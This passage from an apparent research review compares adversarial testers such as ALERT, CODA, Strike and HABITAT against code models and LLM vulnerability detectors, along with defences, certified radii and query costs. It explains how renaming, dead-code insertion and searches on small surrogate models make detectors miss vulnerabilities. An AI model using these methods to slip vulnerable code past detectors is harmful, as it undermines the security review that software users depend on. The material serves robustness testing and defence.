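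The table shows success rates against CodeBERT on vulnerability prediction, which the paper calls defect detection. Two defences, RoPGen and SPACE, retrain the model. RoPGen uses code rewritten in other styles, and SPACE uses small changes to the model's input vectors.

| Tester | No defence | RoPGen | SPACE | ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 36.12% | 20.50% | 23.40% | 8.80% |
| ALERT | 46.80% | 21.47% | 29.85% | 8.74% |
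| CODA | 44.39% | 23.34% | 28.64% | 11.70% |
| Average | 42.43% | 21.77% | 27.29% | 9.74% |

Accuracy on ordinary programs stayed at about 62%. The voting needs no training, whereas RoPGen needed about 39 hours. However, voting raises the time per prediction from about 0.01 seconds to 0.72 seconds. The success rates appear to come from variants made in advance, since Han and colleagues don't describe a new search against the defended model.

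They do provide something that neither a replay test nor a fresh attack can give, a certified radius. This is a number of names that an attacker may change without altering the vote, whatever the new names are. Suppose a program has h names, each copy leaves k of them unaltered, and the attacker has changed r. The chance that a copy still shows at least one of the attacker's names is

β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k),

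where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Let p_low and p_high be lower and upper estimates of the share of copies that the model classifies correctly. The vote is safe if

p_low − β · p_high > 0.5.

For example, in a program with ten names, where each copy leaves one unaltered, β is 0.2 if the attacker changes two names. With p_low = 0.95 and p_high = 1, the result is 0.75, so the vote is safe. It is still safe with four changed names, where the result is 0.55, but with five the result is 0.45, so the certified radius is 4.

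On vulnerability prediction, the average radius was 1.63 out of 6.55 names, and on clone detection it was 2.39 out of 8.20. An attacker who changes more names than a program's radius may still succeed. The certificate also covers only renaming, so it does not protect against CODA's structural edits.

The proof also does not fully cover the version of ENBECOME that Han and colleagues tested. It treats the altered names as completely hidden, so that a copy of the original and a copy of the variant become identical when all of the attacker's names are altered. ENBECOME only edits characters in those names. A copy in which `queue` has become `queXe` still differs from one in which `buffer` has become `bufXer`, and the model could respond to the difference. The guarantee would hold if ENBECOME replaced each chosen name with the same neutral placeholder.

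## How the testers compare by task, cost and model size

Teams choosing a tester to find faults or supply retraining data have to compare papers whose experiments differ. Researchers fine-tune their own copies of the target models and usually run competing testers themselves. For ALERT on vulnerability prediction with CodeBERT, Tian and colleagues report a success rate of 53.62%, Duan and colleagues 50.49%, and Yang, He and colleagues 78.35%.

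The table covers the two tasks that most of the papers share. Each figure is an average over the models listed. Du and colleagues took their vulnerable programs from the OWASP Benchmark. The other vulnerability prediction experiments all appear to have used Devign, although Duan and colleagues name a different dataset.

| Task | Experiment | Target models | ALERT | CODA | Another tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
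| Vulnerability | Tian and colleagues | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 | 71.1% | 94.4% | CARROT: 51.8% |
| Vulnerability | Duan and colleagues | CodeBERT, CodeGPT, CodeT5 | 63.1% | 93.3% | Strike: 98.5% |
| Vulnerability | Yang, He and colleagues | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 | 79.6% | – | HogVul: 92.9% |
| Vulnerability | Wen and colleagues | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 | 70.8% | – | RNNS with genetic algorithm: 80.8% |
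| Vulnerability | *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 | 67.7% | – | RNNS: 80.1% |
| Vulnerability | Han and colleagues | CodeBERT | 46.8% | 44.4% | MHM: 36.1% |
| Vulnerability (OWASP) | Du and colleagues | CodeBERT, CodeGPT, PLBART | 8.8% | – | MHM: 37.3% |
| Clones | Tian and colleagues | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 | 16.7% | 38.0% | CARROT: 12.4% |
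| Clones | Duan and colleagues | CodeBERT, CodeGPT, CodeT5 | 17.9% | 24.6% | Strike: 35.5% |
| Clones | Wen and colleagues | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 | 16.1% | – | RNNS with genetic algorithm: 20.6% |
| Clones | *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 | 22.8% | – | RNNS: 42.5% |
| Clones | Du and colleagues | CodeBERT, CodeGPT, PLBART | 10.1% | – | MHM: 45.6% |

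### Which results hold up

ALERT's averages on the same three models are fairly stable, ranging from 68% to 80% on Devign and from 16% to 23% on clone detection. The high figure from Yang, He and colleagues comes almost entirely from CodeBERT, where their result is 25 points above that of Tian and colleagues. On GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, the two papers' results differ by about 2 points or less.

The copy of CodeBERT that Yang, He and colleagues trained may have had lower confidence in its answers. ALERT changed 78% of its correct predictions but lowered its confidence by only 0.14 on average, or about 0.18 for each changed prediction. Its confidence in the changed predictions therefore probably averaged 0.68 or less before the attack.

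Different copies of the same model can also differ in accuracy. On authorship attribution, the three models that Wen and colleagues trained were 75% to 83% accurate, while those of Tian and colleagues were 89% to 92% accurate, even though both teams had 528 training files and 132 test files.

On vulnerability prediction, Tian and colleagues found CODA 23 points ahead of ALERT, and Duan and colleagues, who were promoting a rival tester, found it 30 points ahead. Han and colleagues, who used both testers to evaluate a defence, found ALERT slightly ahead. Jung and colleagues measured nearly equal averages for the two testers across six detectors.

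Han and colleagues report a 44% success rate for CODA on CodeBERT, about half the 90% that Tian and colleagues report. ALERT's success rate differs by only 7 points between the two studies, so a more robust copy of CodeBERT in Han and colleagues' study is unlikely to be the main reason for CODA's lower rate. The two teams probably ran CODA differently.

On clone detection, CODA averaged 38.0% in its developers' experiments and 24.6% in those of Duan and colleagues, who tested CodeGPT instead of GraphCodeBERT. That substitution does not explain the gap, because CODA's average also fell on the two models that both teams tested, CodeBERT and CodeT5, from 43.4% to 27.7%. ALERT's average on those models barely changed (21.0% and 20.5%), so CODA's lead over it shrank from 22 points to 7.

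Other testers have also done less well in independent experiments. Duan and colleagues found that ITGen's lead over ALERT was much smaller than Huang and colleagues had reported, and that BeamAttack did worse than ALERT on both code summarisation and clone detection. No paper in the table reports an independent test of HogVul or Strike.

HogVul averages 92.9% on Devign, slightly below the 94.4% that CODA's developers reported three years earlier. But when Yang, He and colleagues ran both testers for an appendix, HogVul led by 2 to 5 points. A difference of a few points between papers is therefore too small to rank two testers.

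### Why success rates differ between tasks

The next table gives averages for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT from Tian and colleagues. It leaves out CodeT5, whose results include a misprinted row.

| Task | Accuracy before the attack | ALERT | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | 63.7% | 65.3% | 92.2% |
| Defect prediction | 84.2% | 70.5% | 95.9% |
| Authorship attribution | 89.9% | 48.6% | 85.5% |
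| Clone detection | 97.2% | 17.9% | 36.0% |
| Functionality classification | 98.4% | 10.6% | 57.1% |

Both testers do much better on the three tasks where the models are at most 90% accurate. One likely reason is that a model that often makes mistakes may be only narrowly right on many other programs.

A two-class model computes a score for each class. If d is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, the probability of the correct class is

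p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A probability of 0.55 corresponds to a d of 0.2, and a probability of 0.98 to a d of 3.9. If a rename lowers d by 0.3 in both cases, the first probability falls to about 0.475, which changes the prediction, while the second falls only to about 0.973.

Narrow margins cannot be the whole explanation. On Devign, HogVul lowered CodeT5's confidence by an average of 0.87, so that confidence must have averaged at least 0.87 to begin with, yet HogVul still changed 97% of CodeT5's predictions. CodeT5 is right only 64% of the time, so despite its confidence it has probably learned few reliable signs of a vulnerability. It may rely instead on names and structures that a tester can change.

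Du and colleagues tested accurate vulnerability detectors, which classified 97% to 99.5% of the OWASP programs correctly. Averaged over five testers and three models, the success rate was 22.62% on vulnerability detection and 24.39% on clone detection, so the usual gap between the tasks nearly disappeared. Accuracy may not be the only cause, because the language and kind of program also changed, from C functions in real projects to a Java test suite.

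High accuracy does not guarantee robustness. PLBART was the most accurate of the three OWASP detectors, at 99.52%, but ALERT fooled it most often, on 17.28% of programs, compared with under 5% each for CodeBERT and CodeGPT.

Clone detection poses a further obstacle because the model compares two programs and the tester changes only one. If both programs sort an array, the tester can rename the variables and rewrite the loops in the first, but the first must still sort the array, and the second still looks like a sort.

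The clones in the training data already differ in names and structure, which probably also helps the models resist attacks. This may be why CODA succeeds less often on clone detection than on functionality classification, although the models are about equally accurate on both.

There is little evidence on defect prediction. CODA's results come from one paper and one dataset, and the figure for CodeT5 could be a misprint. Sun and colleagues tested AdvSel on this task, but they did not test CODA. Some papers, including the one by Han and colleagues, call vulnerability prediction "defect detection", so a result under that name may not be about defect prediction.

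The labels for defect prediction are also less reliable after an edit. One of the original classes is "time limit exceeded", which depends on a program's speed as well as its output. An edit that preserves the output but slows the program down could change the correct class.

### Does CODA need the fewest queries or the most?

Tian and colleagues found that CODA made fewer queries than CARROT and ALERT on every task and model. Duan and colleagues also found that CODA needed fewer queries than Strike, BeamAttack and ALERT on clone detection. On vulnerability detection, however, CODA needed the most queries of the three testers they ran, and ALERT needed the fewest. On a detector built from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, CODA averaged 1,549 queries per function and Strike averaged 806.

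Both findings can be true because CODA may query the model once for every pair of variable and candidate name, so the number of queries depends on how many names the references supply. With 10 variables and 100 names, there are 1,000 pairs, and a search that finds a fault a fifth of the way through them takes 200 queries. If the 64 references supply 600 names, nine or ten each, there are 6,000 pairs, and a search that finds a fault a fifth of the way through takes 1,200 queries.

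These invented figures are in a realistic range. ALERT averaged 807 queries on vulnerability prediction in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*. If CODA saves about three-quarters of ALERT's queries, as its developers report, it would need about 200. But in Duan and colleagues' experiments, Strike averaged about 1,200 queries on this task, and CODA needed more than Strike.

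Neither team reports how many names CODA collected, so this explanation is only a possibility. Duan and colleagues used CODA's recommended settings, so the number of references should have been the same. The number of names could still have differed if the programs were different, or if one version of the software also collected function and macro names.

The number of queries ALERT needs also varies widely. It averaged about 2,700 queries per program against the OWASP detectors, more than three times its average on Devign, because most of its searches failed and ran to the end.

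### What a query count leaves out

The papers also define the average differently. Suppose a tester finds faults in 50 of 100 programs, using 100 queries for each success and 1,000 for each failure. It makes 55,000 queries in total, which gives three possible averages:

| Definition | Average |
|---|---|
| All queries divided by all programs | 550 |
| Queries in successful searches divided by successes | 100 |
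| All queries divided by successes | 1,100 |

Tian et al. and Duan et al. average the number of queries over all target inputs, while Yang, He et al. count queries per successful attack. Wen et al. also say their count covers successful variants, but only its ratios are usable.

These averages exclude work done outside the target model, such as CODA's selection of references or Strike's requests to a language model. A tester can therefore make few queries and still be slow. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, StyleTransfer made less than a third as many queries as MHM but took 14.7 minutes per program, compared with 4.4 for MHM. StyleTransfer spent most of that time rewriting code.

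Running time includes this work but can be compared only within a single experiment. On the Qwen detector, CODA took about two and a half times as long as Strike, even counting the time Strike's language model took. Asgari and colleagues recommend that researchers report both queries and running time, give exact formulas for their measures, and show how uncertain the results are. Most of the comparisons above would be easier to interpret if the papers had done this.

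### Do larger models resist these edits?

Large language models have the same weakness, at least on vulnerability detection. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which renaming variables, reordering code or changing its formatting made them perform worse. It is less clear whether they are more robust than CodeBERT.

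On authorship attribution, by contrast, Dipongkor and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models. Their GPT-4 rewrites fooled CodeBERT (125 million parameters) on 17.83% of programs, DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) on 28.74%, and Code Llama on 56.57%. These models also differ in architecture and training data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of size. A better test would compare several sizes of the same model.

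Differences in setup can easily hide any effect of model size. Duan and colleagues found that CODA succeeded on 96% of functions against the Qwen detector, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Jung and colleagues measured only 10% and 13% on Devign against detectors with 2 and 3 billion parameters. However, they attacked only functions that contained a vulnerability, while Duan and colleagues attacked functions with and without one.

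*SoK* (2025) compares six large language models and one smaller type of transformer on vulnerability detection in C and C++. Robustness varied widely and had little correlation with accuracy on unaltered code. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for a given task, though it may help explain why some tasks are easier to attack than others.

An attacker may not need to query the large model while searching for adversarial variants. In *A Small Leak Sinks All*, Li and Tang (2025) built HABITAT, a tester that develops its variants on small encoders such as CodeBERT. It hides parts of a program to find the positions that most affect the encoder's vector, then chooses among six kinds of insertion at each position, including unused variables, loops that never run, and comments.

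To choose an insertion, HABITAT uses a bandit algorithm, which balances options that have worked well against options it has rarely tried. Option a gets the score

Q(a) + α √(2 ln t / N(a)),

where Q(a) is its estimated value, N(a) is the number of times HABITAT has tried it, t is the total number of tries and α controls how much the algorithm explores. Suppose HABITAT has tried an unused variable four times, with an average reward of 0.3, and a comment once, with a reward of 0.2. If α is 0.2, the scores are 0.48 and 0.56, so it tries the comment next.

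Li and Tang ran these variants on large language models for code and report success rates of up to 64%. One of the six insertions, the Python statement `print("")`, is not strictly harmless because it prints a blank line, which changes the program's output.

Other work also finds that edits transfer. In *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), changed identifiers misled several code-search models and a system that uses a large language model to find code in a repository. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports that code edits could reverse more than 87% of correct vulnerability detections on every model tested except GPT-5-mini.

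Edits chosen without a search can do much less damage. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied a fixed set of rewrites to vulnerable code. The performance of UniXcoder, another small pre-trained model, fell by only 0.1% on average, though most of the other models lost more. A tester that searches for edits might still find a harmful one.

The most recent evidence concerns AI agents, which can use tools and solve problems in many steps. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* tested several combinations of model and agent software, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex. The agents' average success rate was 32.8% on the original code. It fell to 26.9% after six standard rewrites from earlier robustness tests, such as inserting dead code and turning loops into recursion, and to 19.1% after more natural changes written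 by another agent.

The agents lost about 18% of their successes with the standard rewrites and about 42% with the natural ones. The agent that wrote the natural rewrites did not design them to hide the vulnerability, and in three cases they made it easier to find. Changes that were weak on their own were sometimes effective when combined with other kinds.

These figures are not comparable with the success rates of CODA or Strike, which keep trying variants until one works. A similar search against an agent would take a lot of computation, because every query would require a complete run of the agent. Searching on a small model first, as HABITAT does, would avoid most of those runs, but Li and Tang tested language models used as classifiers, not agents.
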